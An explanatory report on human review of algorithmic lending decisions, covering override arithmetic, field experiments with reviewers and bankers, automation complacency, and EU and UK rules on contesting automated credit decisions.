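The reviewers who made 200 overrides caught more than twice as many of the model's mistakes as those who made 50, yet they ended up with 70 more errors overall. Without overrides there would be 100 errors, and n overrides, of which r are right, change that to 100 + n − 2r. Overrides therefore reduce errors only when more than half of them are right.

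Overrides reduce errors only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. This is hard to achieve, because a reviewer who overrode this model at random would be right only one time in ten. The task gets harder as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the model's mistakes. If the model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the reviewer catches 60 and must wrongly override fewer than 60 of the 900 correct decisions, or 6.7%, to reduce errors overall. If the model makes only 50 mistakes, the reviewer catches 30, and the limit falls to about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

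An average can also hide bad overrides. Suppose reviewers make 100 overrides and 55 are right, which reduces the errors from 100 to 90. If 40 of the first 50 were right, those 50 reduced the errors to 70, and the other 50, with only 15 right, raised them to 90. The reviewers should have stopped after the first 50, even though more than half of all their overrides were right.

### When one kind of error costs more

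A wrongful denial and a wrongful approval rarely cost the same, although the one-half rule assumes they do. In the earlier example of a $5,000 loan, the lender gave up $400 by refusing someone who would have repaid, but lost $3,600 when a borrower defaulted.

If an override could either correct an error that costs a or create one that costs b, it raises expected profit only when its chance of being right is above b/(a + b). A reviewer who approves someone the model refused risks $3,600 to gain $400, so the chance must be above 90%. A reviewer who refuses someone the model approved risks $400 to save $3,600, so the chance need only be above 10%. Equally accurate overrides can therefore have very different effects on the lender's profit, depending on their direction.

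| Overrides | Errors afterwards | Profit if all are approvals | Profit if all are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, of which 30 right | 90 | −$60,000 | +$100,000 |
| 200, of which 70 right | 160 | −$440,000 | +$200,000 |

The most profitable result in the table also had 60 more errors than the model made alone. Reviewers turned away 130 people who would have repaid to avoid lending to 70 who would not. A lender that judges reviewers only by losses from default will encourage this trade-off.

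Counting the applicant's loss changes the thresholds. Suppose a wrongful denial also costs the applicant $1,200, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, which brings the total cost to $1,600. If we ignore what a default costs the borrower, a reviewer should approve a refused applicant when the chance of being right is above 69%, and refuse an approved one only when that chance is above 31%. Whether an override is worthwhile therefore depends partly on whose losses count, and experiments cannot settle that question.

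### More information and explanations in microloans

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a related field experiment with a large Asian company that makes microloans (very small loans). According to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), an article based partly on an interview with Lu, some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Others saw about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and location records that showed visits to malls or hospitals.

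| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| The model alone, with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| People with about 70 facts and the model's explanations | 3.1% |

People improved on the model only when they had both the extra facts and the explanations. This partly conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that people added something in every condition. The two studies used different measures, which may explain the difference. They also share two researchers, so where they agree, they are not independent confirmation of each other.

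The default rate is the less informative measure because it covers only approved loans. Suppose a model approves 500 people, 26 of whom (5.2%) would default. If a reviewer refuses 100 of the 500, including 14 of the 26, the default rate falls to 3%, even though 86 of the 100 overrides were wrong. Lu and Zhang also report better prediction accuracy, so greater strictness probably does not explain their whole result. The share of good applicants that each group approved would give a clearer measure of how much strictness contributed.

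Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to what they call active rethinking. When the model highlighted an unfamiliar fact, evaluators connected it with other facts they had overlooked, some of which revealed a mistake by the model. Lu and Zhang advise leaving borderline cases to the model and having people re-examine cases whose facts don't form a consistent pattern. Many lenders instead refer applicants near the cut-off for human review. Under that system, nobody would review an applicant who is far from the cut-off but whose file is full of conflicting signs.

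The explanations also helped to reduce a gender gap. The model relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness, and men are more likely than women to play. Evaluators who saw the reasons alongside the fuller file reduced the resulting bias, but it is less certain that they did so by recognising the problem. A separate microloan study by Lu, Xiyang Hu, Yan Huang and Beibei Li, described on Lu's research page, found that human evaluators favoured women. If the gaming variable worked against women, evaluators with the same preference would have narrowed the gap without noticing the model's flaw. The lower default rate fits better with real corrections, but a direct test would compare how evaluators treated men and women with the same gaming habits.

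Collecting 70 facts about each applicant is expensive, and many of these facts are intrusive. Lu told the business school that a company with little data should consider whether more data or a better model would be a better use of its money than getting people and AI to work together.

### A slider for suppliers

The microloan evaluators had no information beyond the file. Suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay after delivery, often know more because they deal with the same customers every month. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested whether such lenders improve on a model when they have more freedom to depart from it.

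An earlier version of the study, *Machine + Man* (2019), covers 428 suppliers and nearly 500,000 customers on Credit2B, a credit-scoring platform. The platform's neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit line, the most the customer could owe. The researchers randomly gave half the suppliers a slider, set at the recommended amount, and told them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw the same scores and recommendations without a slider.

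Departures from the recommended credit lines grew by 18% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers moved credit between customers without lending more overall, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. The payments are the stronger evidence, since a credit score is itself a prediction.

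The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no clear difference, perhaps because the model already had enough information about them. The special issue's editors describe a similar pattern at a US chain of car-parts stores. When the chain let people adjust the forecasts behind its inventory orders, profit rose by 4.92% on average, and products with less historical data were among those that benefited most.

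The slider made credit risk worse where suppliers competed for the same customers. But those suppliers also received more orders later, so they may have accepted the risk to win business. Costello and colleagues could not observe the suppliers' incentives, so they could not fully separate the effect of better information from the effect of wanting to make a sale.

A slider may not work as well in consumer lending. A supplier sees a customer's orders and payments every month, while a reviewer at a consumer lender may see an applicant only once. The supplier can reduce a credit line that was too generous the following month, but a lender can't take back a three-year loan. A supplier also earns a profit on the goods as well as on the credit. The experiment was short, and one of the researchers, Anna Costello, sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Suppliers without a slider could still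 depart from the model, so the experiment tested the effect of giving people more discretion rather than comparing people with software.

The closest consumer equivalent of these little-known firms is an applicant with almost no credit history. A reviewer might help such a person by looking at rent receipts or calling an employer, but rereading the same thin credit file would add little.

### When the reviewer knows nothing extra

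If a reviewer has no additional information, a simpler recommendation may work better than a detailed one. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, so both kinds of error cost them the same. Some had no AI, some saw the model's exact risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

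The group with the 50% threshold was the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over the group that saw the exact score and 6 points over the group without AI. It also decided about 7% faster than the group with the exact score. A reviewer who sees a 58% chance of repayment may hesitate and refuse, whereas "above 50%" is a clear answer.

The 4-point improvement closed 40% of the gap to an ideal decision-maker, so even the best group was still about 6 points short. The specialists' own reading of an application added nothing useful to the model's score, so the ideal was close to following the 50% signal every time. The override arithmetic then implies that wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by about 6 in every 100 decisions. Less experienced specialists did worse without AI but gained more from it, apparently because they were more willing to rely on it.

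People may not adjust how much they rely on their own judgment to suit how much they know. An experimental study by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), summarised by the special issue's editors, found that people tend to average their own prediction and the algorithm's in fixed proportions. For example, if a reviewer estimates the risk of default at 30% and the model's estimate is 10%, a reviewer who always splits the difference will settle on 20%. That is probably too low if the applicant has just told the reviewer that she is losing her job, and probably too high if the reviewer has seen only the file the model used. In three experiments on predicting demand, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to act on their own information.

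What applicants write may be becoming less useful to reviewers. In an experiment described on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with AI help from 0% to 75%. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without raising the default rate. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications became too alike for evaluators to tell good borrowers from bad ones. Evaluators then put in less effort, approved fewer applicants and made worse decisions. Reviewers may therefore need to rely more on documents and conversations than on applicants' writing.

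### How a lender could apply the results

The experiments support showing the model's reasons to reviewers who have enough information to test them. The screen should also list the facts the model used, so that a reviewer can tell whether a payslip or a phone call has revealed something new. If a reviewer will see only a few facts and can't obtain more, it may be better to show the recommendation without reasons, or to leave the reviewer out of the decision.

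Software can direct reviewers to files with conflicting signals, including files far from the cut-off. Liu's loan officers similarly looked for soft information when they saw alarming figures. Giving reviewers fewer, better-chosen files should also limit the haste and fatigue that *The Value of Man in AI Man* associates with less profitable decisions.

Whether reviewers should decide before they see the recommendation is less clear. Wang and colleagues' evaluators did, which reveals what each would have decided alone. But *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) provides evidence against deciding first. A Chinese lender that accepts cars as collateral first gave its loan officers an algorithm's score as advice, and later let the algorithm decide but allowed officers to override it. Under the second system, officers made only modest changes, and the gap in loan-to-value ratios between local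 and non-local borrowers shrank substantially. The lender did not run the two systems at the same time, so other changes may have contributed. A lender could measure reviewers' judgment without doubling their work by having them decide first on a random sample of files.

Lu also recommends clear rules on when staff may override the model and regular reviews of how overrides affect each kind of error. To do this, the lender has to record the model's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any difference. It should count approvals and refusals separately because their costs are so different.

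A lender can judge an override that approves a loan by whether the borrower repays, but to judge one that refuses a loan, it needs to make test loans. Suppose reviewers have refused 200 people the model would have approved, and the lender lends to 20 of them chosen at random. If 35% of the overrides were right, as in the earlier example, about seven of the 20 should default. If only one or two do, roughly nine in ten of the people refused would have repaid, and the overrides are no longer earning the lender money.

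## Do bank staff and customers notice flawed recommendations?

Reviewers can sometimes improve on a good credit model, but people also expect them to stop a bad one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do by giving professionals a model that discriminated and telling them so. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report that 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy followed this model as often as one designed to be fair. But they mostly ignored both models, so the result is poor evidence of over-reliance.

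### Bankers who knew that the model discriminated

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending version, a loan of 100 points would grow to 300, and each applicant decided how many of the 300 to give back. They returned 108 on average. The researchers then trained models to predict who would repay the most.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned €4.30 for every 100 points that one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The other 706 participants, from human resources, chose whom to hire for a mental arithmetic test.

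Some professionals decided alone, some saw grades from a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a discriminatory model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned those using the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The experiment therefore tested whether people correct a flaw they know about, which should be easier than noticing a hidden one.

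The table shows the average number of points the bankers' chosen borrowers returned.

| Bankers' group | Number of bankers | Points returned | Points if they had always followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 225 | 109 | – |
| Fair model | 239 | 107 | 115 |
| Discriminatory model | 241 | 110 | 120 |

The bankers did about as well as if they had picked borrowers at random. The last column may overstate how well the models perform, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and did not test them on new ones.

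Across both professions, participants chose the applicant with the much better grade only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. EU Policy Lab (2024), the JRC's policy unit, likewise said in an early summary that participants "largely ignored AI advice".

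### The biases that participants added

Even this slight influence changed whom participants chose. Without a model, they chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. The fair model removed this preference for women. The discriminatory model pushed choices towards men, and among male participants it produced a bias against women. It also made participants less likely to choose Italians. Participants did not correct the discrimination, but they limited its effect by ignoring most of the advice.

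German participants also had a bias towards their own country. The regression estimates imply that, without a model, they chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian participants chose the two about equally. The fair model did not change the Germans' preference. Most participants were open about such preferences beforehand, with only 10% calling nationality irrelevant and 17% calling gender irrelevant.

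These results are less clear for lending alone. Bankers without a model showed no significant bias by gender or nationality, so the preference for women came mainly from human resources professionals. Because Gaudeul and colleagues estimated the models' effects on discrimination for both professions together, it is uncertain how much the discriminatory model changed lending decisions.

A fair model could in theory make a biased reviewer more effective at discriminating. Someone who prefers men but judges applicants poorly will sometimes choose a woman by mistake, and accurate grades from the model would prevent those mistakes. In the experiment, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a model, so there was no sign of this effect. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) goes further than the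 data when it suggests that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment better supports the conclusion that oversight does not reliably remove it.

Participants rated the two models about equally fair, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it. A lender therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they catch bad recommendations.

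### A banker's effect on investment advice

Bankers took more notice of a model in an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans. Its predictions of whether a borrower would default were correct 73% of the time. In September 2021, 27 bankers each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the network's risk rating. They earned money for correct recommendations.

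The rating brought the bankers' final recommendations closer to the AI's, but the two still differed in 30% of cases. On average, the bankers' advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not reduce the quality of the AI's advice, since chance could explain the difference. But with only 27 bankers, the results are consistent with a range from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. A 3-point loss would mean the bankers were right in slightly under half of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

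The researchers then gave customers at two branches money to invest in ten of the loans. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and made a final choice. One group learned that the advice came from AI, and a second that it came from a banker working with AI. A third received the banker's advice without learning that AI was involved. Seven of the ten recommendations were right in both sets of advice.

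Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans, and this left them better off. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the joint advice mainly because they felt more comfortable with a person behind it, not because they expected it to be more accurate.

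Customers benefited from trusting the advice because most of it was right. They would have lost money if most of it had been wrong, and their trust could also make the three bad recommendations more persuasive. The main result measures how closely customers followed the advice overall, so it doesn't show whether they noticed those three.

A refused borrower, by contrast, has reason to hope that the bank made a mistake. But if she hears that a loan officer reviewed her application, she may assume that the officer already checked for mistakes and decide not to dispute the refusal. The savings-bank experiment did not test whether this happens.

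### Why people stop checking a reliable system

Both experiments were too short to test whether boredom makes people miss errors. The JRC's participants made 12 choices, and the savings bank's staff took about ten minutes. A reviewer at a lender may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which workers miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

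The market-research firm IDC has similarly warned of "vigilance atrophy" among staff who oversee AI in company finance, according to Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026). In IDC's survey, between 70% and 74% of finance and accounting respondents reviewed only exceptions or kept a person involved in most decisions. The survey covers work such as invoices and payments rather than lending, and the reported figures do not include how many errors staff missed. Both reports provide stronger evidence that people are concerned about oversight than that poor oversight has caused harm.

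Paying less attention can be a sensible response to a good model. Suppose a careful check of a file takes ten minutes and catches 60% of the model's mistakes. On average, a reviewer will find a mistake after just under three hours of checking if the model is wrong in 10% of files, but only after almost 28 hours if it is wrong in 1%. A reviewer with a daily target to meet will be tempted to skim.

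A better model can lead to worse decisions if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 files and an alert reviewer catches six, leaving four. A second model makes five mistakes in the same number of files, but its reviewer has relaxed and catches only 10% of them, leaving an average of 4.5.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, found this pattern in an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters screened 44 résumés. Some worked without AI, and others got recommendations from a better or a worse system. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. Yang and colleagues cite the study as an example of over-reliance.

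The JRC's participants made the opposite mistake, possibly because they never learned which applicants had repaid and so had no reason to start trusting the model. Some complained about this in follow-up interviews. Staff at a lender usually have longer to form a view of their model.

Complacency does little harm while a model works well, because a recommendation that nobody checked can still be right. It becomes dangerous when the software develops a fault, such as misreading an income field, because reviewers who have seen months of sound refusals have little reason to suspect the faulty ones.

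### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In 2019, before most of these experiments, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether LendingClub borrowers would default. Seeing a model's prediction made the workers more accurate, but they still did worse than the model alone. They also judged the model's accuracy poorly and did not rely on it more when it was right. The workers weren't lenders, so the experiments with bankers are better evidence about bank staff.

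*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. They assume that people will catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. It also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employee who approved its output.

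Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The employee absorbs the blame when the system fails, just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

Green wrote about governments, but lenders can also overstate human oversight, as some banks in the ECB's workshops did. The savings-bank experiment fits part of Green's argument, because involving a banker made customers trust the advice more but did not make the advice more accurate.

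Green proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. The public could then review and reject the plan. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers similarly argued that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how it worked. But the researchers do not regard oversight as hopeless, and they cite child-welfare workers who corrected wrong advice. Tests of oversight would measure whether reviewers catch errors, not whether their review counts as genuine in law.

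### Training, time and authority

Supporters of human oversight reply that many reviewers have never had a fair chance to do the job. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, a 2026 opinion column, warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. The same staff would then have a tenth of the time for each. The column recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop a decision and training them on cases with planted errors. It also suggests periods of hands-on work, because lenders often automate the junior jobs in which credit analysts used to learn. IDC recommends showing the original documents next to the AI's output for comparison.

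The microloan experiments offer some support for this reply, since people in them improved on a model when they had rich information and could see its reasons. The JRC's participants saw reasons and were free to disagree, but they had no extra information, no feedback and no training in when to override. Their failure therefore does not show that better-prepared reviewers would fail too.

Green's proposal is compatible with better training, because an institution could train its reviewers and then test them. The disagreement is about what should happen until the reviewers pass. Green would not let an institution rely on them, which might mean not using the algorithm at all. A lender could then return decisions to loan officers, whose borrowers defaulted more often than the software's in the randomized car-loan experiment. A lender could also keep the model and remove the reviewers after a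 failed test, leaving applicants with nobody to whom they could explain a missed payment. A testing rule therefore needs to compare the model and its reviewers with the realistic alternatives, including loan officers working alone.

### From simulated tasks to working lenders

The JRC's task differed from lending. Its borrowers repaid out of fairness or generosity, while a real borrower's ability to repay depends heavily on income and other debts. Bankers chose between two strangers instead of approving or refusing one applicant, and earned an average of only €4.40 from their choices. The task was also unfamiliar, and 558 of the 1,512 banking professionals who began the survey failed questions that checked whether they understood it.

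Participants in the experiment couldn't call an applicant or ask for a document, so the results can't show how well reviewers make such enquiries. These enquiries are most useful in ambiguous cases, where HIIG, a German research institute that studied credit lending, considers human judgment indispensable.

The bias towards people from one's own area is more likely to also occur at banks, because loan officers at two Chinese lenders, the one in Zhejiang and the one that accepts cars as collateral, showed signs of it. Its size may differ, however, because bank employees who fear disciplinary action may hide or resist preferences that the JRC's participants stated openly. Complacency could be worse at a bank, where the work continues for months.

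A lender can test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations in their ordinary work, using old files whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it plants 60 over several months and the reviewers catch 18. Their true detection rate is probably between 18% and 42%, so the lender could not claim that they catch half of such errors. It should also count how many correct recommendations they overturn, and make sure no planted decision reaches a customer.

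Planted errors are less useful for detecting discrimination, which may not be visible in any single file. A model that marks down certain postcodes can disadvantage one nationality even when every refusal has a plausible reason. To detect this, a lender has to compare decisions across groups of similar applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations, because reviewers can add biases of their own.

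## The European right to have a person review a credit decision

Many applicants who are refused credit in the European Union can now demand that a person review the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Since 20 November 2026, a directive on consumer credit has also let applicants demand a review when the decision was only partly automated. But neither law specifies what the reviewer must do, and the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not correct a model they knew was discriminatory.

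### The ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Applicants do not have to invoke this right, because the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

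A lender may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. The lender must then at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Because the ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, lenders could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then claiming that a person decided. Europe's data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2018, under which human involvement must be more than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding law, but they describe genuine human review in more detail than Article 22 does.

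### How a credit score became a decision

The case before the Court of Justice concerned another possible way around Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and a different company refuses the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong.

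SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse in 2018 and lost in 2020. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

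The Court began with the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The preamble uses it for any measure that significantly affects a person, so the Court found it broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The remaining question was whether a score has a significant effect when the lender makes the final decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low, so the score largely determines the outcome before anyone at the bank acts.

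The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The lender might have to, but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. To close this gap, the Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The calculation is then unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law provided one, because the relevant statute covered the use of scores but not their creation.

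The ruling relies on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and refusal rates alone can't provide one. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. Staff at one bank refuse them because of the score, while staff at the other examine payslips and bank statements and usually reach the same conclusion. Only the first bank draws strongly on the score. To tell the banks apart, a court would have to look at files in which the score and the documents conflicted.

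It is also uncertain how far the ruling covers a bank's own model. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of German consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) take the ruling to mean that a process remains automated if an employee merely accepts the software's recommendation. This reading fits the Court's aim of preventing lenders from avoiding Article 22. But the case was about a score that one company sent to another, so the Court did not have to decide how thoroughly a bank's employee must review a recommendation from the bank's own software.

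### What the applicant can learn about a score

A later case dealt with how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and a second court asked what the company had to provide.

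The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

The scorecard from the first section shows why this would help. One missed payment raised the applicant's estimated risk of default from 4.7% to 11.9%, above the lender's 10% cut-off. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she knows to check that entry and can dispute it if it is wrong. She would not learn which entry to check from a general description of how scorecards work. Neither explanation would reveal a badly estimated weight, because she has no way of knowing how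 much a missed payment should count.

A company can no longer withhold information from an applicant simply by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### What the Consumer Credit Directive adds

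The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR apply only when a decision is fully automated. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which governs consumer credit, applies more broadly, whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It would apply even when a loan officer makes the decision herself but takes a computer-generated score into account. Muller, in slides for the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes this scope as wider than the GDPR's.

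The applicant can request and obtain human intervention, which the Directive defines as three rights. She can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the loan decision.

The lender must inform her of these rights. If it refuses her credit, it must tell her without delay that it has done so, that it used an automated assessment, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If it refused her because of a credit database check, it must also give her the result, details of the database and the categories of data it took into account, so she knows where to look for a wrong entry.

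According to the preamble in the Council of the EU (2023) text, a lender doesn't have to grant credit after a human review, and even an applicant who passes the assessment has no right to a credit contract. A reviewer also can't approve someone out of sympathy, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed.

The Directive is less clear about price. An applicant who gets a loan at a high interest rate can ask for an explanation of the assessment, but the right to a review refers to "the decision on the granting of the credit" and does not mention the rate. A separate article requires lenders that personalise an offer by automated means to tell the consumer. A borrower who pays more because of a wrong entry may therefore learn that software influenced her offer but have no clear right to have a person reconsider the price.

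The Directive also forbids lenders to take information from social networks, use sensitive data such as health records, or base an assessment only on credit history. Lenders in the EU probably could not legally use some of the 70 facts that evaluators saw in the Asian microloan experiment, such as location records showing visits to hospitals.

### Which loans and countries the Directive covers

The Directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" purchases and loans below €200, which the previous directive left out. It does not cover mortgages or business loans, so homeowners like Wells Fargo's customers and small firms like those that borrow from the Zhejiang lender would have no right to a review under it. It also exempts interest-free credit that a seller offers without a third party, if the customer must pay within 50 days (14 days for large online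 sellers). Applicants for some of the excluded loans can still rely on the GDPR if the decision is fully automated.

EU countries had until November 2025 to pass their own laws, but several were late. Germany adopted its law in May 2026. The new rules took effect on 20 November 2026 in Germany, Austria, Ireland and Greece. Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) reports that the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed its bill only on 6 October, and the bill was still awaiting final approval at the end of that month.

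The Austrian law closely follows the Directive's wording on explanation and review, according to a summary in Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). This is intentional because, according to the Austrian Parliament's notes on the government's bill, countries may not depart from the Directive on matters it covers, even to give consumers stronger protection. A country might therefore be unable to guarantee a review within five days, for example.

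Germany has gone further on related matters. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) reports that German law bars companies from using age, sex, name, address or payments into and out of bank accounts to calculate scores, and lets people find out the criteria and their weights. It is unclear how far these limits apply to scorecards that banks build for themselves. The ban on using sex may not make scores fairer. At the US lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied, a model that ignored gender overestimated the risk of lending to women.

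Under another German rule, which deals with agency conflict, lenders may no longer tie the pay of employees who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. The US car lender's commission of $41 per contract would break this rule. A bonus that depends only on avoiding defaults would seem to be allowed, though it would give a reviewer a reason to uphold every doubtful refusal.

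### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that supply these systems will have to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse their output. Lenders that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

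These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Mittelstand Cafe. For about a year, applicants can therefore demand a review under the Directive while the AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority is not yet in force.

Even then, the duties may not apply to every lender. As Singh and colleagues noted, the Act may not cover traditional scorecards. It is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which many German banks appear to use. The Directive avoids this problem by referring to automated processing, whatever the method.

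### A more permissive rule in Britain

The Consumer Credit Directive does not apply in Britain, and the SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the ban in Article 22 with a general permission. A lender may fully automate significant decisions on most legal grounds if it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

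The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a lender must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can define it through regulations.

If software alone refused an applicant, British and EU rules may differ little, because she can ask for human intervention under both. They differ more if an employee took part. An applicant in the EU can still request a review, because the assessment involved software. In Britain, the lender can argue that the employee's involvement was meaningful and that the safeguards therefore do not apply. The British rule thus depends more on the definition of meaningful involvement, which has not yet been written.

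### How people take part in German lending

Züger and colleagues studied what employees do in practice. They used published research to draw a model of the lending process, showing the people, the computer systems and the connections between them. They revised it after a discussion with 13 experts, and again after 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of those interviewed worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to IT. The others included staff from SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin, debt counsellors, a researcher and a lawyer. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

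In their model, an applicant applies online or at a branch. The bank's software combines the bank's own records, such as income and account history, with an outside score, usually from SCHUFA, and displays the result as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the software gives no clear result, so the file goes to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. According to the interviewees, these systems follow rules set by managers and do not use machine learning.

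People influence a loan decision long before anyone reviews it. Managers choose the rules, IT staff program them, and front-desk staff help applicants enter their details correctly. Someone applying online may do so without any staff involved, and the form may have no field for a fact that matters. One banker complained that the forms have no free-text box, so information that doesn't fit is lost.

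Züger and colleagues compare these tasks with nine roles that the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified for people in automated systems. They add a role for handling special cases. Employees in this role recognise when the software cannot represent someone's circumstances, and they process the application another way. One banker described a home loan to parents on parental leave. He had not expected the bank to grant it, but a colleague understood the situation and told him to do everything manually.

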